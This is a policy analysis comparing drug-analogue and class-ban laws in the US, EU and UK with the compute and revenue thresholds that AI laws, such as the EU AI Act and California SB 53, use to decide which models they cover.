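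The Analogue Act is supposed to cover a drug before it is listed, which is also when the least is known about it. Prosecutors therefore have to rely on the Act most when their evidence is likely to be weakest.

Governments have also tried controlling precursors, the chemicals from which manufacturers make drugs, with much the same result. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/314* (2026) added nine precursors to the EU's controlled list. Manufacturers use eight of them to make synthetic cathinones, the family of stimulants that includes mephedrone, and one to make amphetamine. EUDA assessed the precursors in 2025, and the controls took effect on 18 September 2026. European authorities had dismantled 53 cathinone production sites in 2023, most of them in Poland (EUDA, 2026).

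The Commission wanted to fix two weaknesses in the existing rules. The definitions miss "designer precursors", new chemicals that manufacturers can use in place of restricted ones, and member states enforce the rules unevenly. Naming nine more chemicals should help with the precursors already in use, but manufacturers could still switch to others that aren't named. The Commission had already proposed a broader revision of the rules at the end of 2025.

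### How often prosecutors use the Act

No one seems to have published a count of Analogue Act prosecutions. In 2012, Stackhouse called prosecutions under federal and state analogue laws "extremely rare." Hartunian's office in northern New York first used the Act in 2009, 23 years after Congress passed it.

When prosecutors bring a case, they can win many convictions and long sentences. Hartunian's office charged 22 people in that first investigation and convicted 20, with sentences of up to 188 months. The supplier in Shanghai and one other defendant were still fugitives in 2016. In North Dakota, after two teenagers died, a seller named Charles Carlton received 246 months and courts convicted 14 others. But Hartunian was choosing successes to present to Congress, so they are weak evidence of the overall conviction rate. Prosecutors can also avoid the Act by using other charges. A California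 man linked to at least 24 tons of synthetic cannabinoids pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to selling misbranded drugs.

Federal courts sentenced 126 people for trafficking fentanyl analogues in the 2019 fiscal year and 348 in 2024, compared with 895 and 3,639 for fentanyl itself. These figures do not show how often prosecutors relied on the Analogue Act, because the analogue counts include drugs that the DEA had already listed by name, for which prosecutors did not need the Act.

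Some cases last more than a decade. Federal agents searched Zencense's warehouse in July 2012. In October 2024 its owners were still awaiting resentencing because the appeals court had overturned some of their convictions. Ritchie had by then served more than seven years.

King and colleagues looked at the American record because the British government's drug advisers had suggested exploring a similar law. They accepted that the Act worked at first, when prosecutors went after many producers and the designer drug problem of the 1980s largely disappeared within a few years. But they doubted that the Act explained the long quiet period afterwards. They noted that Canada, New Zealand and parts of Australia had passed similar laws and rarely used them, and that DEA representatives had advised Britain against copying the Act.

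They concluded that an analogue law would probably do little to reduce supply or use. Officials would still have to police a growing range of substances that only detailed laboratory work can tell apart. They thought bans on whole chemical classes had the same problem, so their objection is mainly about enforcement. There may also have been more activity during the quiet period than there appeared to be. According to Stackhouse, research-chemical websites operated for more than five years before law enforcement became aware of the drugs.

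### Whether a rarely used law still deters

A law with few prosecutions may still be working by keeping people out of the trade, and there is some evidence of this. After Operation Web Tryp, the remaining research-chemical sellers became more cautious and their customer base shrank back to a small group of enthusiasts. An interviewee quoted in AlterNet (2017) credited a later wave of Analogue Act prosecutions with reducing the variety of drugs on sale, though that is only one person's impression.

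In Duluth, Minnesota, a 2011 state law deterred most sellers of synthetic drugs, but their customers moved to one who kept selling. The law banned many of the drugs by name and tightened the state's own analogue rules. Most of the city's head shops, which sell smoking equipment, stopped selling incense and bath salts. Jim Carlson, who owned a shop called The Last Place on Earth, switched to compounds that the ban did not name. With no competitors left, his shop took in about $16,000 a day. Police raided it 84 days after the ban took effect, but prosecutors did not charge Carlson at the time, and the shop reopened. A federal jury convicted him in 2013.

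Even listing a drug by name has had mixed results. Calls to US poison centres about bath salts peaked in June 2011, fell after 14 states banned cathinones the next month, and dropped by 42 percent in November, just after a federal ban. Stackhouse suspects that removing one especially dangerous ingredient, MDPV, caused much of the fall. Calls about synthetic cannabinoids kept rising for months after the federal ban on five of them.

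Some sellers claim that a clear warning would have stopped them. In Bloomberg Law's *Calling the Designer Drug 'Hotline'* (2019), Ritchie says he would have stopped selling XLR-11 if he had even suspected that the DEA might treat it as an analogue. Amy Herrig, whom a Texas jury acquitted of analogue charges, says her shops threw away hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of stock as drugs were banned. Both had an obvious interest in making these claims, and Zencense's secret storage units make Ritchie's hard to believe. Still, if even some sellers are telling the truth, publishing a list of suspected analogues would be an inexpensive way to deter them.

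The DEA answers individual questions. A Bloomberg Law reporter asked about one synthetic cannabinoid and, a few weeks later, received a letter saying the agency considered it an analogue. But the reporter had to give a physical address, which might deter a seller who is unsure whether the business is legal. A DEA chemist has testified against publishing a list of analogues because new ones appear too quickly for it to be complete. Sellers might well treat anything missing from such a list as permitted, though many already treat the schedules that way.

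## Do bans on whole classes, quantities or effects close the gap?

Under an analogue law, nobody can be sure that a new drug is illegal until a jury has decided. Legislators can settle more of the question in advance by banning a whole family of molecules, limiting how much of an ingredient a product may contain, or banning an effect whatever the chemistry behind it. The United States has tried a class ban on relatives of fentanyl and a numerical limit for hemp. The United Kingdom also uses class definitions, and in 2016 it added a general ban on supplying mind-altering substances.

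### The fentanyl family

A class definition states a chemical core and a set of changes to it, and controls every compound those changes could produce. In February 2018 the DEA used its emergency powers to put a class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. Until then, federal scheduling had generally named individual drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Congress extended the emergency order several times, then made the ban permanent on 16 July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act.

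The definition works through the parts of the fentanyl molecule. At the centre is a piperidine ring, which has five carbon atoms and a nitrogen. A phenethyl group, which is a short carbon chain with a six-carbon ring on its end, hangs from one side. On the other side is a second nitrogen atom, which carries another six-carbon ring (the aniline ring) and a three-carbon piece called a propionyl group. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes:

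1. Some other single ring replaces the ring at the end of the phenethyl group.
2. The phenethyl group gains attachments of eight listed kinds, such as a fluorine atom or a carbon chain.
3. The piperidine ring gains attachments from a similar list of ten.
4. Some other aromatic ring, meaning a flat and unusually stable one, replaces the aniline ring.
5. Another acyl group replaces the propionyl group. Acyl groups attach through a carbon atom that has a double bond to oxygen.

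Butyryl fentanyl, the drug in the *McCray* case, is an example of the last change, since its acyl group has four carbon atoms instead of fentanyl's three. It is not formally in the class, because the Act excludes any drug that already has its own entry in a schedule.

A chemist can combine the five changes, so the class is large. If each change had only five options, plus the option of leaving that part of the molecule alone, the class would have 6^5 − 1 = 7,775 members. The real lists of options are longer. The Congressional Research Service says only that the class is finite and includes thousands of chemicals.

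To prove that a drug is in the class, a prosecutor needs a chemist to identify the molecule and check it against the five changes. The jury does not have to decide whether two structures are substantially similar or whether the seller meant the product for human consumption. The Act also lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a substance missing from the list is still illegal if it fits. The DEA chemist who opposed a public list of analogues thought it could never be complete. An incomplete list does less harm here, because a seller who doesn't find a compound on it can still check the definition.

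Brisson would replace the Analogue Act with bans like this one, each covering one type of drug. Brisson argues that drugs of one type resemble each other in predictable ways. Synthetic cathinones share a parent molecule, for example, and Brisson counts seven structural families of synthetic cannabinoids. Rhode Island banned all seven in 2013 and added a catch-all provision for new ones. Chemists could still invent a drug outside the banned families, but Brisson expects that this would take longer and cost more, which would make the trade less profitable.

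This argument is convincing about proof and fair notice but less so about the chemistry, because Brisson assumes that small changes to a molecule generally make little difference to what it does. The five fentanyl relatives that Åstrand and colleagues tested are a counterexample. They all differ from fentanyl in the acyl group, so the last of the five changes describes them all, but they ranged from potent to weak activators of the opioid receptor.

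Nobody knows what effects many drugs in the class have, whether people would abuse them, or whether they have medical uses. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this is why the DEA never made the ban permanent through its own procedures, which require evidence about a drug's effects. Congress legislated instead, which it could do without that evidence. The R Street Institute objects that this bypasses the assessment each drug would otherwise get. It also points out that fentanyl is a useful medicine, so some of its relatives might be too, perhaps with less potential for abuse, and that Schedule I status makes it harder to find out.

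The HALT Fentanyl Act partly addresses this objection. A scientist already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can start a project 30 days after notifying the government if one of three federal departments funds it or it involves a drug that the FDA has cleared for investigational use. When an unregistered scientist applies, the DEA has 45 days to grant registration or begin proceedings to refuse it. Brisson had also asked for research exceptions. But the Act lacks a fast procedure for lifting controls on a compound that turns out to be harmless, which several rival bills included. It also applies mandatory minimum sentences to some offences involving the class, so a defendant could face one over a harmless compound.

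The definition can also miss dangerous drugs, such as a fentanyl relative with a change that isn't among the five, or a strong opioid with a different core. The proposed Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act of 2019 would have avoided this by adding to Schedule I "mu opioid receptor agonists", which are drugs that activate the receptor on which morphine and fentanyl act. This functional definition would cover a new opioid with any structure, but someone would have to test what each new compound does before anyone knew whether it was illegal.

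### Cannabinoids and an athlete's foot cream

Synthetic cannabinoids are harder to define as a class than fentanyl's relatives, because chemists can change almost every part of them. The UK has had to revise its definition repeatedly. Certara (2026), which sells software for checking compounds against drug laws, says the 2016 wording was too restrictive for researchers. An amendment in 2019 made thousands of compounds available for drug discovery.

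The government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has since proposed widening the definition again in response to Cumyl-PeGaClone, a new cannabinoid linked to seizures and deaths. The proposal would allow for different cores, different groups bridging the parts of the molecule, and modified or missing side chains. Each of these changes reduces what a compound must have in common with known cannabinoids for the law to apply to it.

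Certara ran large collections of compounds through its software to see which ones the proposed wording would cover. The matches included bifonazole, an antifungal for athlete's foot; dexmedetomidine, a sedative for intensive-care patients; a related veterinary sedative; and a drug in late-stage trials for agitation in people with Alzheimer's disease. The Advisory Council had suggested that no commercial products would be affected. Certara has an interest in finding such problems, but any competent chemist can check whether a molecule fits a written definition.

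These medicines are not controlled as cannabinoids now, because the wider definition was still a proposal in August 2026. The government had banned Cumyl-PeGaClone quickly but was moving more slowly on the class. The Advisory Council had recommended consulting universities, chemical suppliers and drug companies before settling the definition's wording, which seems wise given what happened in 2016.

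### Hemp and the 0.3 percent limit

Hemp and marijuana are the same species, *Cannabis sativa*. In 2018 Congress defined hemp as the plant, and anything derived from it, with no more than 0.3 percent by dry weight of delta-9 THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. Anything within that limit was no longer marijuana under federal law. Like the compute thresholds in AI law, the limit was attractive because it replaced an argument about resemblance with a measurement.

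The limit applied only to delta-9 THC, but the definition covered "all derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids, isomers" of the plant. Isomers are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Delta-8 THC and delta-10 THC are isomers of delta-9 THC and are also intoxicating. The plant contains only small amounts of them, but manufacturers can make them from other cannabinoids. A product could therefore be strongly intoxicating and contain almost no delta-9 THC. Sellers also offered flower rich in THCA, an acid that can turn into THC when heated.

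The limit was also a percentage, so a heavier product could contain a larger dose. A 4-gram gummy could contain 4,000 × 0.003 = 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC, ignoring any water in it. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, gives a gummy with only 5 milligrams as an example of what some petrol stations sell. So even a company that used only delta-9 THC could make an intoxicating sweet within the limit by adding enough sugar and gelatine.

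The DEA tried to narrow the exception by interpretation. It accepted that delta-8 THC from the plant could be hemp, but argued that THCO, a compound that does not occur in cannabis, could not. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025) explains that one federal appeals court rejected that argument and held that THCO fell within the definition. Another had already ruled that delta-8 THC did. It might be more accurate to say that Congress combined a very broad rule on what counts as derived from the plant with a very narrow limit on what the product could contain than to blame a drafting error, as opponents of the trade do.

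Congress rewrote the definition in November 2025, about seven years after the original. The new version has several parts:

- The 0.3 percent limit now applies to total THC, including THCA, so switching from delta-9 to delta-8 no longer helps.
- A finished product may contain at most 0.4 milligrams per container of THC and other cannabinoids with similar effects, or that companies market as having similar effects. A 5-milligram gummy exceeds this by a factor of 12.5.
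- Products are excluded from hemp if they contain cannabinoids that the plant cannot make, or cannabinoids that it can make but that someone manufactured outside it.

The rule against manufacture outside the plant depends on origin alone. Delta-8 THC made in a factory is the same molecule as delta-8 THC from a leaf, but only the delta-8 from the leaf can be hemp, so a case may depend on production records as much as on chemistry. The phrase "similar effects" adds a functional test like the one in the Analogue Act, but the Secretary of Health and Human Services decides which cannabinoids meet it, which should be more predictable than leaving the decision to each jury.

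The law would be even more predictable if sellers knew what the government had decided. It gave the FDA 90 days to publish lists of the cannabinoids the plant can make and of those with effects similar to THC's. The FDA had not published them as of 28 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026).

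The new definition's exclusion of products containing cannabinoids that the plant cannot make took effect as planned on 12 November 2026. A temporary spending law passed in September had postponed the rest of the definition, including the limits on total THC and on the amount per container, until 11 December. Reed reported on 3 December that those limits were still due to start on 11 December, with no grace period for products already in shops. Fourteen Republican senators had urged President Trump to oppose any further delay. A bipartisan bill introduced on 17 November would instead raise the concentration limit to 1 percent, keep restrictions on synthetic cannabinoids and set a minimum age of 21.

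The new limit may exclude too much. Some oils sold for their cannabidiol (CBD), a non-intoxicating compound, contain traces of THC above 0.4 milligrams per container. In December 2025, the president signed an order asking officials to work with Congress on a definition that would keep suitable CBD products available. The US Hemp Roundtable, which represents the industry, says the limits would eliminate 95 percent of hemp cannabinoid products. An industry group has an incentive to give a high figure, but the limits were meant to remove most of these products from sale.

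The products may stay on sale despite the ban. In *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* (2025), the Congressional Research Service doubts that the FDA and the DEA have enough resources to enforce the ban broadly. Minnesota law allows some low-dose hemp drinks and edibles, and in July 2026 the state's cannabis regulator expected them to remain on sale, though in fewer shops. The new wording closes the gap in the definition, but federal enforcement could still be limited, much as it is for state-licensed marijuana.

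### Britain's ban on an effect

The UK moved furthest from defining drugs by their chemical structure. The *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* applies to any substance that can have a "psychoactive effect" on someone who takes it, unless the substance is exempt. A substance has such an effect if it changes someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act does not require resemblance to another drug, a minimum strength or evidence of harm.

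This definition would cover coffee and beer, so the Act needs a list of exemptions. The list includes food, alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, medicines and drugs already controlled by the older Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Ministers can add exemptions after consulting the Advisory Council, if both Houses of Parliament approve, but they can remove only those that ministers added. The ban on an effect therefore still relies on a named list of what it does not cover. A new psychoactive substance is banned until someone exempts it, the reverse of how the American schedules work.

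The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to produce, supply, import or export a psychoactive substance for people to take. Possession for personal use is legal, except in prisons and other places of custody. A supplier is guilty if they ought to have suspected that the substance was psychoactive and were reckless about whether somebody would take it for its effects. That should make a "not for human consumption" label much less useful to sellers than it was in the United States, since a prosecutor need not prove that the seller intended anyone to consume the product.

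2 Hare Court (2017), a barristers' chambers in London, criticised the definition as vague. Kangs Solicitors, a law firm, thought forensic scientists might struggle to prove in court that a compound can affect the mind. American prosecutors had already had the same difficulty with new drugs that nobody had studied.

Judging by the first two and a half years, those fears were exaggerated. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that some defendants had argued that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was exempt as a medicinal product, some that it was not psychoactive, and others had disputed whether synthetic cannabinoids were psychoactive. The courts rejected all three challenges, and the Court of Appeal's decisions on nitrous oxide bound lower courts. These were fairly easy cases, however, because the effects of laughing gas have long been known. They do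 not show how a court would treat a truly unfamiliar compound.

Alkyl nitrites, or "poppers", were a harder case. People inhale them for a brief rush, so they seem to fit the definition, but the UK Police Law Blog treats them as outside the Act, citing a Home Office letter of 22 March 2016. The definition requires a substance to affect a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The argument for leaving poppers out is that they act on blood vessels, and any effect on the mind is only a consequence of this. On that view, even a ban on an effect can depend on how the effect comes about, so two products could make a buyer feel equally light-headed and only one would be illegal.

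### What happened after the British ban

The Act's main aims were to end open sales, stop the cycle of new drugs replacing banned ones, and reduce use and harm. The Home Office review found the clearest success with open sales. Police forces identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling new psychoactive substances, and most British websites that sold them had removed them or closed before the Act took effect in May 2016. Police made 492 arrests by the end of that year. The Analogue Act never had a comparable effect on American shops.

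Some of the trade moved to street dealers, who became the main source, particularly of synthetic cannabinoids. Sales on the dark web continued much as before. Prices seem to have risen, as one would expect if the ban made the drugs harder to obtain, but the evidence comes mostly from interviews because nobody collected systematic data.

Use fell considerably among adults, mostly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs. The ban applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, but the review gives two reasons to credit the Act with much of the fall: overall drug use did not drop at the same time, and people did not seem any less willing to admit in surveys to using these drugs. Use did not change significantly among children under 16, and the Act does not seem to have affected the use of nitrous oxide. In prisons, use of synthetic cannabinoids stayed widespread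 and in some cases grew, even though prisons were the one setting where the Act made possession an offence.

The evidence on harm is weaker. Enquiries to the national poisons service fell, but they had started falling before the Act. Deaths linked to the drugs decreased in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. Samples tested in Wales became more potent, but this was also happening in other countries. According to the review, harm probably fell because fewer people used the drugs, so those who carried on may have been no safer.

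The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), which the drug policy campaign group published the same day, called the review an admission of extensive failure. They were largely describing the same findings, but the Home Office gave more weight to the shops and the general population, while Transform gave more to street dealing, children and homeless people. "Most" seems generous, because the Act clearly met one aim, partly met two and did not meet the fourth.

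The effect ban did not achieve its aim of ending the supply of new drugs, which kept appearing in British samples after 2016, although the samples were few. Changing a molecule does not take it outside a ban on its effect, but the Home Office offers two explanations for why new drugs kept appearing. Manufacturers sell to many countries, so they may be designing drugs to avoid other countries' laws. Or they may still be trying to avoid Britain's own Misuse of Drugs Act, which has stronger penalties and defines drugs by their structure. The government has kept using that older law for the drugs that worry it most. It brought a group of synthetic cannabinoids under the Act in December 2016, seven months after the effect ban began, and ten years later its advisers were still revising the chemical definition.

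## How do AI laws decide which models they cover?

AI laws mostly use a numerical limit, like the 0.3 percent limit for hemp, rather than a similarity test like the Analogue Act's. The European Union and three American states identify the most powerful models mainly by training compute, and the main federal bill would do the same. The American laws also apply a revenue test, which is neither structural nor functional because it concerns the developer rather than the model.

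| Law | Status, December 2026 | What triggers coverage | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Wide range of abilities; in practice, over 10^23 FLOP plus language, image or video output | Functional, with a partly structural indicator |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | Abilities on a par with the most advanced models; presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Functional, with a structural presumption |
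| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Structural, plus company size |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Structural, plus company size |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; main duties in 2028 | Same as California | Structural, plus company size |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending | At least $5 million of compute for one model and $100 million in a year | Spending on compute |
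| Federal FRONTIER Act | Pending | Over 10^26 operations; more duties at two levels of revenue and AI spending | Structural, plus company size |

### Two tiers in the European Union

The first tier of the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which the Act defines as models that show "significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Their developers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The definition is functional but does not specify how much generality is significant.

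The European Commission decided that it could not list every ability a general-purpose model must have. Its July 2025 guidelines use an indicator instead: a model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The number comes from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. By the usual formula, a model of exactly that size would reach the threshold after

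10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens

or about 17 trillion. A model ten times larger would need only a tenth as many. The Commission had first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It raised the figure because the smaller models it had used as examples were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

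The compute indicator can wrongly include or exclude a model. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer with an unusual model must therefore apply the vague definition that the threshold was supposed to replace.

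The second tier is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do above 10^25 FLOP. The procedure works as follows:

1. The developer estimates the total compute before the main training run begins. If it will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.
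2. The developer may argue in its notification that this model is an exception. It has to provide the evidence, such as actual or forecast test results showing that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission regards these as ways of managing a risk that still exists.
3. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument they end, though it can reopen the question if the facts change.

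The drug schedules have no equivalent of the second step. Naloxegol stayed in Schedule II, harmless or not, until the DEA changed the schedule.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

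The presumption's threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, but "the most advanced models" keep improving. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and was among the strongest models of 2024. A company releasing a model with the same compute and abilities today would still have to notify the Commission, but it would have a good argument for an exemption.

This mismatch was causing concern by early 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not promised one.

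The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists later deadlines for high-risk uses and a new ban on some systems that make sexual images, but no change to either compute threshold. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

### A protein model outside the definition

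Because the Commission's indicator depends partly on a model's type of output, it can exclude a model that carries a risk the Act names. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. ESM3 works with a protein's chain of amino acids, its three-dimensional shape and its biological function. A user supplies part of this information and the model predicts the rest. These predictions could help scientists develop vaccines and other treatments.

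ESM3 might also help someone develop a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divided that process into seven stages and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these ratings subjective and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much risk in practice.

ESM3 produces proteins, not language, images or video, so it does not meet the Commission's indicator. The guidelines also give models of weather or physical systems as out-of-scope examples, and ESM3 looks more like those than like a chatbot. Yet the AI Act's preamble mentions biological risks and lower barriers to developing weapons when it describes systemic risk, and an annex on designating models gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs or outputs.

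The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose. A narrow reading of the first tier therefore also excludes models from the second. Drug analogue laws failed to cover the plant *Salvia divinorum* in a similar way, because its active ingredient resembled no listed drug.

Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest ESM3 model, with 1.4 billion parameters, passes the first compute threshold easily, with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That looks like a mistake. They give 771 billion training tokens, so the usual formula yields

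6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

which is about a fifteenth of the threshold. The same sum for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, gives 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure probably belongs to that one.

The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the smallest model. Anyone can download it, while users can reach the larger versions only through an online service with safety filters. They propose, among other changes, removing or widening the language condition in the guidelines, which the Commission could do without new legislation. This would cover the largest version, but the smallest would still be below the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

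Two of their other proposals could cover both. The Commission could read "significant generality" to include a wide range of tasks within biology, and designate ESM3. Or the EU could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. The amendment would be more secure but take much longer.

### The American template

American state laws cover fewer models. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier model", a foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to many tasks. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Because integer operations also count, a developer cannot get under the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

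California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU threshold but less than half of California's.

Under SB 53, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. Two companies with identical models could therefore have different duties, whereas the identity of a listed substance in drug law does not depend on its owner's wealth.

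SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by what a model might do, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. But this functional definition only determines what a covered developer has to assess, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is outside the law however dangerous it is. The California Legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies may also come to pose catastrophic risks and that another law may then be needed.

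An early version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent over $5 million on compute for one frontier model and over $100 million on training such models in total. It also defined distillation, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced its definitions with California's. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex (2026), so older summaries of the RAISE Act describe tests that are no longer in it.

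The amended act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must register with a state office, which will publish a list of their names. Which companies appear on the list will depend on the compute and revenue tests and on whether they register.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue tests as the other two states' laws, and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as following one regulatory template.

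The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would extend the 10^26 test nationwide. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has different financial tests, which look back over 36 months:

- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
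- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Government-licensed private organisations would assess whether it manages catastrophic risk adequately.

Because the federal bill counts spending, it can classify a company as large even if the company has raised a lot of money but sold little. A start-up that trained a frontier model, spent $2 billion and earned $100 million over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. A laboratory with the same spending and no revenue would not be large under the federal bill or the state laws.

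### Michigan's price tag

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) sets its thresholds in dollars rather than operations. It would cover a developer that has made at least one foundation model using $5 million or more of compute and has used at least $100 million of compute on foundation models in the past 12 months. The bill values compute at US cloud prices at the time of use, so a company that owns its chips cannot claim a lower cost.

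The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or about 14 million chip-hours on A100 chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical peak. At an assumed cloud price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $28 million. The model would meet the $5 million condition, though it has only about a sixteenth of the compute required by SB 53. Its developer would be covered if it had also used enough compute on other models that year to bring the total cost to $100 million.

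A spending test allows more computing as prices fall. If the price of an operation halved, a developer could do twice as many before reaching the limit. This keeps the test aimed at companies with large budgets, but it also exempts increasingly capable models each year. The test could also cause disputes about prices, because large customers often negotiate discounts and the bill gives no method for finding the "prevailing" rate.

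Once Michigan's bill covers a developer, it potentially covers all of that developer's foundation models. The developer's safety plan must explain how it excludes models that pose little risk, so the developer makes the first decision about which models matter. The bill has not become law. The last action LegiPlex (2025) records is a second referral on 18 September 2025.

### Why legislators chose compute

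SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to prefer ones that let developers know early whether they are covered, are simple to apply, and can be checked by outsiders. Compute does well on the first two criteria. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the EU can ask for a compute estimate before there is a finished model to test.

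Compute is also simple. The European Commission points out that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, so a law does not need a separate limit for each. Legislators can use a compute limit to leave out most small companies without naming the large ones. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and says it will keep looking for other measures that small developers could use easily.

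Regulators have trouble checking compute from outside because they cannot measure it from the finished model. The EU asks developers to report their estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it, but this helps only if they report. The Illinois audits will not solve the problem either, because they apply only to developers already above the thresholds. A company that wrongly put its compute at 9 × 10^25 would not have to hire an auditor. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish their accounts, but it provides no information about the model.

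### Who can move the line

Any fixed number will go out of date, so it matters who can change it and how quickly. The European Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold, or add other indicators, through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. A 2025 federal bill, which also uses 10^26 operations, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

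The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by regulation but never lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10^26 operations, which may be a reason to raise the threshold. But the official could not lower it in response to better algorithms, even though they let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. If dangerous abilities became possible at 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold. The DEA, by contrast, can add a dangerous drug to Schedule I temporarily on 30 days' notice.

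### Resemblance to a prohibited model

No AI law in force appears to cover a model because it resembles a prohibited one. The laws in the table require developers to document, assess and report. They do not prohibit particular models, so there is no banned model for a new one to resemble.

The EU bans some AI systems, which it defines by purpose or effect. The ban added in 2026 covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown notes that it applies both to systems sold for that purpose and to those sold without reasonable safeguards against it. It is more like Britain's ban on psychoactive substances than an analogue law, because it applies regardless of which model a system uses or how it was built.

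The EU's rules on systemic risk come closest to an analogue test, since they compare a model with the most advanced ones. Unlike drug analogue laws, though, they compare only capabilities, and the models used for comparison are legal. Designation also gives developers clear notice, because their duties start when the Commission informs them. The position is less clear for an undesignated model that matches the most advanced ones but was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Under the Act's wording, such a model already belongs in the systemic-risk tier, so its developer has to judge whether it is similar enough, much as the seller of a new drug does.

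The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act use the Analogue Act's key phrase, "substantially similar", but apply it to information. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already public in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The phrase therefore reduces what a developer has to assess, while in drug law it extends the ban to new substances.

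## Why do some powerful models fall below the compute threshold?

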